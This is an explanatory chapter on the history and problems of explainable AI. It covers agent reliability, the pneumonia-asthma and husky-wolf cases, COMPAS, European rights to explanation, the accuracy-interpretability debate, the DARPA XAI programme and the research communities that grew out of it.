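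A language model's reliability is harder to judge than a classifier's. The ImageNet network had one task, so a single error rate described it fairly well. A language model's error rate differs for every type of request, so a user who has seen it write twenty good letters has learned little about how well it adds up invoices. Its mistakes are also hard to spot, because when it invents a fact, which researchers call a hallucination, the sentence can be as fluent and confident as a correct one. The user needs to know which statements to check and where to check them.

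Experience with chatbots has also changed what people expect from other software labelled "AI". *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) examines automated job interviews, in which applicants answer a system instead of a person. Five interviewees recalled that employers' emails had used phrases such as "AI-based" or "our conversational platform". One applicant said that "calling it 'AI' made me expect a conversation". Some had expected the system to build on their answers as ChatGPT does, and when it did not, they were disappointed and trusted it less. Another applicant would have adjusted their expectations if the employer had said beforehand that the interview was static. The employers could have avoided at least some of this disappointment by describing the software accurately.

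### Carrying a job over hours or days

A chatbot answers a request and waits for the next, whereas an AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal. Typically the user states the goal, and a language model selects a first action, such as opening a web page or running a program. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which selects the next action. This continues until the model marks the job as complete or reaches a time or cost limit.

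Companies have marketed such agents as workers. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced its programming agent Devin as an "AI software engineer" and a teammate. Early in 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes and runs programs on the user's computer. If the word "AI" was enough to make job applicants expect a conversation, "teammate" may well lead buyers to expect someone who asks about unclear instructions and mentions problems early.

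Workers have not always shared the companies' expectations. Lee and colleagues cite workshops in which Allison Woodruff and others discussed generative AI with 54 knowledge workers from seven industries. Participants often expected it to do menial tasks, with people reviewing the results. They also worried that it would erode their skills and dehumanise their work. The workshops took place before the agents of 2025, so opinions may have changed since.

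Long jobs are difficult partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a job has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the probability of finishing the job correctly is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100 steps. Raising p to 0.999 increases the probability for 100 steps to about 90%. Real agents differ from this model because they can notice and correct some errors, while a single misunderstanding can affect many steps. But the calculation shows why good results on short tasks do not guarantee good results on long ones, and why a small improvement in reliability can make much longer jobs possible.

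An agent might spend four hours reconciling a company's invoices and use the wrong exchange rate from the third step onwards. The final table may still look orderly. To rely on it, the accountant needs to know how the agent interpreted the task, which assumptions it made and which results it checked. If the accountant learns about the exchange rate after ten minutes, they can correct it and lose little work, but if they learn about it after four hours, somebody has to redo the work.

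How much a user knows about an agent's work depends on how the two divide it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, define levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and so knows most of what has happened, while an observer knows only what the agent reports or its records show, yet may still have to answer for the result.

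### What happened when AI systems entered workplaces

Lee and colleagues studied this division of responsibility by interviewing 16 American workers, six in health care, five in finance and five in management or in jobs that software scheduled. In sessions of about an hour and a half at their workplaces, participants also demonstrated the systems they used. These systems gave diagnoses, loan decisions, work schedules or other recommendations, and the researchers also counted software based on written rules. The interviews predate a 2024 publication based on the second half of the same sessions, so they are not evidence about the agents of 2025 and 2026. They do show what can happen when an organisation gives software part of a colleague's or manager's authority.

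The researchers found three roles:

| Role of the system | Who makes the decision | Who has to answer for it | What workers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, in health care | The clinician | The clinician | When the output may be unreliable, and what the alternatives are |
| Arbiter, in finance | The system | The banker or loan officer who faces the customer | Why the system refused a loan, and what would change the result |
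| Manager, in scheduling, hiring and similar work | The system's output is the default | Anyone who departs from the default | How the system distributes work over time, and by what criteria |

Each role occurred mainly in one type of work, so the study cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the industry. It also had only 16 participants, too few to show how common these experiences are.

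The loan officers had the least authority over decisions they had to defend. One bank manager said the system did their former work faster and in larger quantities but "leaves us in the dark". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could not explain the difference and could only apologise. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The managers believed the system had missed something important, but they had few ways to add this information or change the recommendation.

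In the third group, some workers had lost contact with the people who used to organise their work. A restaurant worker wanted to know why the same colleague always got the same station, and suspected that the system favoured speed. He also missed talking to managers and co-workers, which he now had much less reason to do. A recruiting director said that the system's recommendation had become the starting point for hiring decisions. Anyone who disagreed with it had to justify that to the team, but following it required little explanation.

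## Why did opaque models create a demand for explanations?

The loan officer who could only apologise to his customer needed a reason he could pass on. The data scientist who maintains the bank's model needs to find out whether it has learned something false. A doctor who receives a prediction has to decide whether to act on it for a particular patient. These needs call for different explanations, although writers on explainable AI often treat them as a single demand.

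In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues date the revival of explanation research to 2016 and trace it to roughly three sources of demand. Deep-learning researchers needed tools to explain their networks' results. The European Union adopted a new data protection law. Industrial companies wanted to use AI in safety-critical systems, where users had to know what they could rely on. They also quote Gerald Peterson, who had already written in 1993 that nobody would use neural networks in critical applications without being convinced of their reliability, and that convincing people would require understanding the networks' inner workings.

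### Asthma and the risk of death

The best-known case of an error in a learned model comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for patients at low risk, also safer.

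The researchers trained several types of model on the records of past patients. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

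Another model consisted of if-then rules learned from the data. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read it. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. According to the summary of a later conference talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers showed the doctors the rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

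The rule described past patients correctly but would have been a dangerous guide to admissions. The hospital needed to know how asthmatic patients would fare without intensive care, and the records only showed how they fared with it. If the hospital had relied on a model that rated these patients as low risk, it would have sent them home without the treatment that had made their risk low. Testing the model on more records could not have exposed the mistake, because the test patients had received the same care and a model that predicted their survival would have scored well.

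The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the asthma pattern because it had trained on the same patients, although nobody had found the pattern inside it. They knew how to remove it, for instance by leaving asthma out of the inputs or retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they decided against using the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive.

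Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

The loan formula that weighted income and missed payments is a special case of this kind of model, in which every curve is a straight line. Here training could bend the curves. The curve for age is flat up to 50, rises slowly until 66, and then climbs steeply until about 90. The most accurate version also had ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age together with cancer. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability of death, so a patient with a score of −2.2 has a risk of about 10%. One extra point, roughly the effect of a fever above 41.5 °C, raises the risk to about 23%.

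This model also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see it on the asthma graph, and a doctor could delete the term or redraw it. The graphs also showed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. A strangely shaped curve for heart rate led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared the records had entered every normal value as 0.

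Finding these errors required both a readable model and a reader who knew enough medicine to doubt what it showed. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would probably have gone unnoticed. The records also contain no correct value for asthma, so the repaired asthma term depends on a doctor's judgement.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The pneumonia researchers found their error by reading an interpretable model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations from LIME, their local surrogate method, could help people find an error in an opaque one. They deliberately trained a faulty classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using features from one of Google's neural networks and 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal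 looked like.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with explanations showing which parts of the image were behind each prediction, and answered again.

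| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped the students identify the snow. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because no control group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and the students never judged a good classifier. Explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall.

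Another of their experiments is more convincing because the flaw came from a real data set. Researchers had long used a collection of internet newsgroup posts to train programs to tell writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. Some words in the posts, such as authors' names, indicate the right answer within the collection but are useless anywhere else. A classifier trained on the original posts got 94.0% of the test posts right, but only 57.3% of a new set of web pages on the two subjects, where guessing would score 50%. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the misleading words and trained a second classifier, which did worse on the test posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

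Anyone who relied on the test result would have chosen the wrong classifier. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, usually chose the right one after seeing explanations for a few posts. Others improved the bad classifier by marking words for deletion. They worked in chains, with the classifier passing from one person to the next for three rounds, and each chain took less than 11 minutes. Like the doctors, they could do this because they had knowledge that the model lacked, in this case that an author's name has nothing to do with the content of a religion.

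### Risk scores in court

A defendant or a loan applicant usually wants to know whether a model's decision about them was justified. In the United States this question arose over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in several states see its scores when they decide on bail or a sentence. Northpointe, the company that sold it, kept the calculation secret.

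In 2013 a Wisconsin judge mentioned scores from a program called COMPAS when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had weighted the information about him. The state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in July 2016, noting that he could check the information itself and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ordered that judges receive such scores with a written warning that, among other things, the calculation is secret.

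Two months before that ruling, the news organisation ProPublica had published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of the scores given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Of the defendants who were not charged with a new crime within two years, 44.9% of those who were black and 23.5% of those who were white had received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups, because similar proportions of the black and white defendants with higher scores reoffended.

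Both claims were correct. In these records black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants, and researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can equalise all the relevant error rates between groups that differ in this way. Suppose that, in each group, a program flags 60% of future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In a group of 100 people, 50 of whom will reoffend, it flags 30 of those 50 and 20 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 50 people who will not reoffend. If only 30 of the 100 will reoffend, it flags 18 of them and 12 others, so it wrongly flags 17% of the 70 people who will not reoffend.

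This dispute was about error rates among thousands of people, which the reporters could measure without knowing the formula, so an explanation of Loomis's score would not have settled it. But Loomis needed the reasons for his own score to contest it, and he could not have learned those from error rates.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

In Europe, lawyers argued for years about whether people affected by automated decisions could demand reasons. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Where Article 22 allows such decisions, it generally gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation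 of the decision itself only in Recital 71, in the non-binding preamble.

Goodman and Flaxman were the first to suggest that these passages together amount to a "right to explanation" (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023, *Bridging the Transparency Gap*). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that the regulation contained no such right, because its binding text did not list explanation among a person's safeguards. They took "the logic involved" to mean a general description of the system, which a company could write before making any decisions about individuals. A refused borrower could ask how the bank scores applicants under either reading, but could ask why the bank had refused them only under Goodman and Flaxman's.

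Other lawyers doubted that the right would help much even if it existed. Edwards and Veale warned of an "illusion of a legal right", since a company might keep making poor automated decisions as long as it explained them, even if nobody could use the explanations to challenge them. They preferred measures to improve the decisions, such as assessing a system's impact. Researchers in explainable AI kept citing the right to justify their designs, although Gyevnar and colleagues could still find no case law on it in 2023.

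The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

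The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, because nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. An expert for the Austrian court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the mathematical formula. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula, which most people could not understand, nor a description of every step is an adequate explanation. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its calculations are too complicated to explain.

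The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have affected the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, the loan applicant could be told that the loan would have been approved with one fewer missed payment. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

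The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation that is faithful, not just plausible. A company that uses a large neural network could find this difficult to provide, because the full calculation is unintelligible and a simpler model that imitates the network is only approximately accurate. The Court of Justice did not say how much approximation the law allows.

The ruling covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, a category the Court of Justice interprets broadly. In an earlier case, SCHUFA Holding (2023), the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's note *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A credit agency is therefore not always exempt just because somebody else made the final decision.

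Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects somebody in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. A European bank covered by this article must therefore give its loan officers the means to explain a refusal.

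The right in Article 86 has probably applied since 2 August 2026, but it is uncertain whether anybody can use it before December 2027. The AI Act became generally applicable on that August date, and Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide from before the latest amendments, gives the same date for Article 86. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the postponed rules as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to credit scoring and similar uses from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it is not on that list. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and people may need those rules in force to use the right.

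### Deciding when to rely on an output

Even a well-tested model that complies with the law will sometimes be wrong, and its users have to decide what to do with each output. Gunning and Aha describe intelligence analysts whose software often raises false alarms. The material it searches also changes, so a model that was reliable last year may not be now. As with the cat pictures, the analysts can't work out from an overall error rate which alarms are false.

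A user in this position may need very little information, if it arrives in time. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist. The driver only needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that they can take over. The detailed record that engineers need to investigate a crash would overwhelm the driver.

An explanation that is good evidence about a model can be poor evidence about a single output. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, which Google's network labelled "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32. The explanation highlighted the fretboard. They argued that this increases trust in the classifier despite the wrong label, because the network's mistake was reasonable. An engineer judging the network might well agree, but the same explanation could make the wrong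 answer more believable to a user who wants to know what type of guitar it is.

Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users to test whether LIME helps people judge individual predictions. These were programs given a list of untrustworthy inputs, and they rejected a prediction if the explanation implied it would change without those inputs. LIME did better than the other explanation methods tested. Real users don't have such a list, and they may not draw the right conclusion even when an explanation shows them an untrustworthy input.

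### Does understanding cost accuracy?

Engineers could meet many of these demands by choosing an interpretable model in the first place. The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. Gunning and Aha describe an apparent "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and illustrate it with a well-known chart that plots one against the other. Deep learning appears as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable.

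Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", meaning it plots no data. A chart with real data would have to specify a task, since the ranking of methods varies by task. It would also have to specify the size of each model and use an agreed scale for explainability. The existing chart illustrates a common impression among researchers but is not evidence for it.

Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy on the pneumonia records and on a much larger dataset of almost 300,000 patients, where the task was to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC for each model. Random forests and LogitBoost are opaque because they combine many small models into one prediction.

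| Model | Readable | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best readable model was slightly ahead on pneumonia and practically level on the second task. Logistic regression, the simplest model, came last on both, but the additive models made up the lost performance without becoming opaque. The neural network of the 1990s is not in the table, but it had beaten logistic regression on these pneumonia records by about 0.02, which would put it close to the best additive model.

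The model for the second task is harder to call readable, because it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to take in. Caruana and colleagues argue that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, and that the software can sort these by importance. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top of the list showed 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

Rudin wants interpretable models to replace black boxes in criminal justice, among other fields. She and several colleagues had trained a three-rule model on the Florida records. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid reported in 2018 that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions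 also matched COMPAS, and that both were right about two times in three.

These results partly reflect how hard it is to predict crime. If an outcome depends largely on chance, or on facts that are not in the records, a complicated model can predict it little better than a simple one. Rudin later developed this observation into a general argument with Lesia Semenova and others. When data are noisy, many different models fit almost equally well, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it does not guarantee that every data set has one.

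Recent evidence on tables of data mostly supports Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off. Opaque models have also improved. In 2022 Hollmann and colleagues introduced TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, which could handle about 1,000 rows. In January 2025 they reported that a second version outperformed the leading opaque methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, but they did not set out to measure its lead over the best interpretable models. A bank can train both types on its own loan records and judge whether the difference in accuracy justifies giving up a readable model.

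Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and text. The columns of a table have meanings because people chose what to record, but a single pixel means nothing, and the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model with five to ten inputs, which can work well in medicine, is unsuitable for text. For images, Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a bird with the heads of known species. These networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. However, critics have shown that two image parts can be similar to the network without looking similar to a person, so even this design isn't fully readable. Rudin and her co-authors acknowledged in 2026 that engineers do not yet have an interpretable design for language models.

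## How did explainability become a research field?

For decades, researchers who wanted people to understand AI systems had no common name for their work. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to 1958, when John McCarthy described programs that would store their knowledge as statements in a formal language, so that people could understand and adapt them. In the 1980s Ryszard Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate". As Martens and colleagues summarise it, people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language. In 1992 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik were looking for ways to visualise what neural networks had learned.

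An army simulation introduced the name "explainable AI" in 2004 but did not bring these lines of work together. DARPA's programme did much more to unite them, because it offered money to anyone who would work under that name. Schwalbe and Finzel, following an earlier survey, credit DARPA with making the term popular among researchers.

### What DARPA wanted

DARPA drew up the programme in 2015 and spent a year consulting researchers. It published its call for proposals on 10 August 2016 and held an information day for applicants the next day. A week later, McGill University's notice *A new research trend?* (2016) described the call as a response to AI whose workings can puzzle even its programmers, which would be a problem in missile systems or drones.

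According to Gunning and Aha, the agency chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and wanted to use psychological research on how people explain things. They believed the early expert systems had shown that a summary of a program's inner workings is not enough.

The intended audience was an end user who depends on a system's output. DARPA listed six questions that such a user might have, each of which needs a different kind of answer:

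- "Why did you do that?" The user needs the reason for one decision.
- "Why not something else?" The user needs a contrast with another possible decision.
- "When do you succeed?" The user needs to know which cases the system handles well.
- "When do you fail?" The user needs to know its typical mistakes.
- "When can I trust you?" The user has to decide whether to rely on the system for a given task.
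- "How do I correct an error?" The user needs a way to change what the system does next time.

DARPA was least ambitious about correcting mistakes. Its call for proposals says only that explanations should "perhaps" convey how to correct them, and the slides for applicants list this ability as "extra credit".

### Three technical strategies

In the call, DARPA suggested three ways to produce explanations, two of which correspond to choices described earlier. Teams could develop interpretable models, such as short lists of rules learned from data, or use "model induction", DARPA's name for fitting a simpler model to an opaque one, as LIME does.

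The remaining strategy, "deep explanation", meant changing neural networks so that they learned features people recognise or produced explanations themselves. For example, a team could train a second network to write a sentence about the first one's output. A DARPA programme update from November 2017 shows a picture labelled as a downy woodpecker, with a sentence describing the black and white plumage and the red spot on the crown.

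The sentence may describe the bird correctly but not how the network recognised it, which could have been by the bark behind the woodpecker. DARPA knew this could happen. In its call, it described training a second network "without explicitly identifying" the original network's features, and also invited methods that "rationalize" plausible explanations. The programme was therefore open from the beginning to plausible explanations that might not reflect how the network reached its decision.

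### Eleven teams and an examiner

DARPA expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and chose eleven. Charles River Analytics, a company that led one of the teams, reported a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, or about $2 million a year, the top of that range. If all the contracts stayed within the range, the eleven teams cost between $35 million and $88 million in total.

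Each team had to include specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. The teams worked on data analysis, in which a system searches images, video or text on an analyst's behalf, or on autonomy, in which a system controls a simulated vehicle, robot or game character. Three teams worked on both.

| Lead organisation | Problem area | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Train additional networks to explain a network's decisions |
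| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiment on a trained network and build a causal model of it |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Represent scenes and plans as graphs of parts, causes and goals |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Give test pilots a way to inspect thousands of a program's decisions |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Autonomy | Have a drone system and its user settle the terms used in explanations |
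| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Explain policies that a program has learned by reinforcement |
| SRI International | Data analysis | Show the visual evidence for an answer beside a written justification |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analysis | Match parts of a network with concepts such as "wheel" |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analysis | Use probabilistic models that users can explore and correct |
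| Texas A&M University | Data analysis | Train a simple model to imitate a neural network |
| Rutgers University | Data analysis | Pick the examples that best teach a person what the model infers |

Charles River Analytics applied its method to a network that detects pedestrians in photographs. According to Gunning and Aha, the team first looked for the network's internal representation of concepts that a user would recognise. It then systematically added or removed these concepts and built a causal model from the effects on the network's output. Software turned the causal model into a short narrative about what had influenced a result and what would have changed it. The narrative is more informative than a list of features that tend to appear with pedestrians, because the researchers had changed each concept themselves and observed the effect.

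A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results, so the developers did not set the standards for their own work. Its plan called for experiments under four conditions:

1. People use the new system without explanations.
2. People use it with an explanation of every output.
3. People use it with parts of the explanations missing.
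4. People use a leading conventional system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing the first two conditions shows what the explanations add. Comparing the second and fourth is closer to the choice a buyer faces, because a system that explains itself well may still be worse than a more accurate one that does not.

The psychology team proposed measuring several things separately, including users' satisfaction with the explanations, the accuracy of their mental model (their understanding of how the system behaves and where it fails), their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system at the right times. These need separate measurements because a user can like an explanation and still be unable to predict the system's next mistake.

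### What the managers concluded in 2021

Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. The programme's managers and its chief evaluator then published their own assessment of what had succeeded and what had failed.

The managers were proudest of the experiments with users, which they considered the best available test of an explanation. About 12,700 people took part. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 worked alone, for example on an online work platform. The managers also found that the most effective teams combined computer science with psychology or human-computer interaction.

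The managers were also surprised that some teams found explainability could improve performance. They had assumed that it reduces performance, and DARPA had illustrated that assumption with a chart that plotted no data. The likely reason for the improvement is that explanations provide extra information for training. A network that learns only the label "woodpecker" can rely on the bark in the background, but one that must also report the colour of the crown has to represent the crown. The managers did not claim that this always works, and could not yet predict when it would.

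Two parts of the original plan failed. One was a computational model that DARPA had asked the psychology team to build. It was meant to predict how effective an explanation would be, so that developers could reject bad explanations before testing them on people. The managers admitted that the model was "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead.

DARPA had also planned to test all the systems on common problems in the second phase, but the managers decided it would be more useful to let the teams explore many different problems. The evaluators therefore developed a system for scoring each experiment's task, users, hypothesis and analysis. A team could score highly for a well-designed study even if the study found that the team's explanations were useless. This probably raised the quality of the experiments, but without common problems nobody could say which of the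 eleven approaches worked best.

The managers found no universal solution because different users need different explanations, and they thought a system that could adapt its explanations to each user was still far beyond the state of the art. Researchers at Berkeley found that users trusted a system more if it could take their advice as well as explain itself. Higher trust is only an improvement if it is warranted, but the managers were intrigued by the result and saw it as a step towards closer collaboration between people and AI.

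This assessment comes from people who ran the programme, and their claim that it stimulated research elsewhere is hard to check. The programme did attract attention, and the 2017 update has a page of 14 press headlines from April to November of that year, including "Can A.I. Be Taught to Explain Itself?"

### Counting the papers

Schwalbe and Finzel describe interest in explanation methods as growing exponentially. They had so much to read that they reviewed surveys instead of individual studies, and they still included more than 50. Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo had already reviewed 53 survey articles in 2020.

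Papers on explainability are difficult to count because researchers use so many terms for the subject. In *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), Alon Jacovi combined a keyword search with manual selection and found 5,199 papers, with a growing share from fields outside computer science. Two years later, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers containing words related to explainability or interpretability. The second search was broader, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the literature tripled in two years. Both counts show that by the early 2020s the field had thousands of papers, far more than any one researcher could read.

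### Four communities

Researchers in the new field met mostly at other fields' conferences. Gunning and Aha mention workshops at two machine-learning conferences (ICML and NeurIPS), a general AI conference (IJCAI) and two conferences on human-computer interaction (CHI and IUI). Some groups later founded their own meetings, such as the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, first held in Lisbon in 2023.

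As the field grew, researchers with different audiences gradually formed separate communities. Many people belong to more than one of those below, but each community has its own idea of a good result.

| Community | Main audience | What counts as success | Typical meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning interpretability | Developers and other researchers | The explanation agrees with the model's behaviour | NeurIPS, ICML |
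| Fairness and accountability | People affected by decisions, and regulators | Somebody can detect and challenge an unfair decision | FAccT |
| Human-centred explainable AI | Users of a system | People understand the system and use it better | CHI, IUI |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Researchers, many of them concerned with AI safety | An account of a network's internal steps survives experiments on the network | Workshops at machine-learning conferences |

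Researchers in **machine-learning interpretability** develop general methods and test them by computation, often without any users. In much of their work, they try to measure how important each input was to an output. Martens and colleagues point out that researchers define importance in several ways, including the gradient (how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input) and the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides credit for a result among those who contributed to it.

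These definitions can give different answers even for the small loan formula, score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.2. By the gradient, missed payments matter more than income, because one more missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 points, while one more unit of income raises it by only 0.5. Shapley values instead divide up the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 5 and one missed payment, which gives a score of 1.9. The refused applicant has an income of 3 and two missed payments, which gives a score of 0.1, or 1.8 points lower. Income accounts for 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1.0 of this difference and missed payments for −0.8 × (2 − 1) = −0.8, so income is now the main reason for the refusal. Both calculations describe the formula correctly, but the applicant would draw different conclusions from them.

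Researchers in the field have also found serious faults in their own methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a network's output. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. A faithful explanation should then have changed completely. Some methods passed this test, but others still highlighted much the same outlines, so their highlights depended more on the picture than on the network.

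**Fairness and accountability.** Researchers in this community began meeting at a workshop in 2014 and have held their own conference, now called FAccT, since 2018. They include lawyers and social scientists, and they worry about who controls an explanation. A bank that refuses a loan can choose among many true explanations. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman which income and job history would have secured the loan, but not that the model would have approved her if she were a man. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named a related trick "fairwashing", in which a company presents a simple model that looks fair as the explanation of an opaque, unfair one.

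An explanation from the organisation that made the decision is therefore weak evidence of fairness. This community relies more on independent audits and published documentation, such as "model cards", which are short reports on how well a model works for different groups of people. An auditor who has the bank's refusal rates for men and women can notice a difference without the bank's explanation.

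**Human-centred explainable AI.** Researchers in this community start with the user's situation and may conclude that the user needs something other than an explanation of the model. In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Upol Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 people who used or worked with AI and showed them an imagined program that recommends a price to a salesperson. The program displayed the technical reasons for the price, along with what colleagues had done with earlier recommendations and why. A salesperson might learn, for example, that a colleague had rejected the suggested price for the same customer last year, which is useful information that studying the model's parameters could not reveal.

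Researchers in mechanistic interpretability treat a trained network as a program whose steps nobody wrote down, and try to reconstruct them. One early method, network dissection, came from researchers at MIT who joined Raytheon BBN's team in the DARPA programme. They show a network many pictures in which people have marked every object and texture, and record where in each picture a single artificial neuron responds most strongly. If those places usually match the marked wheels, they count the neuron as a wheel detector. The team hoped to use such matches to produce explanations such as "this is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

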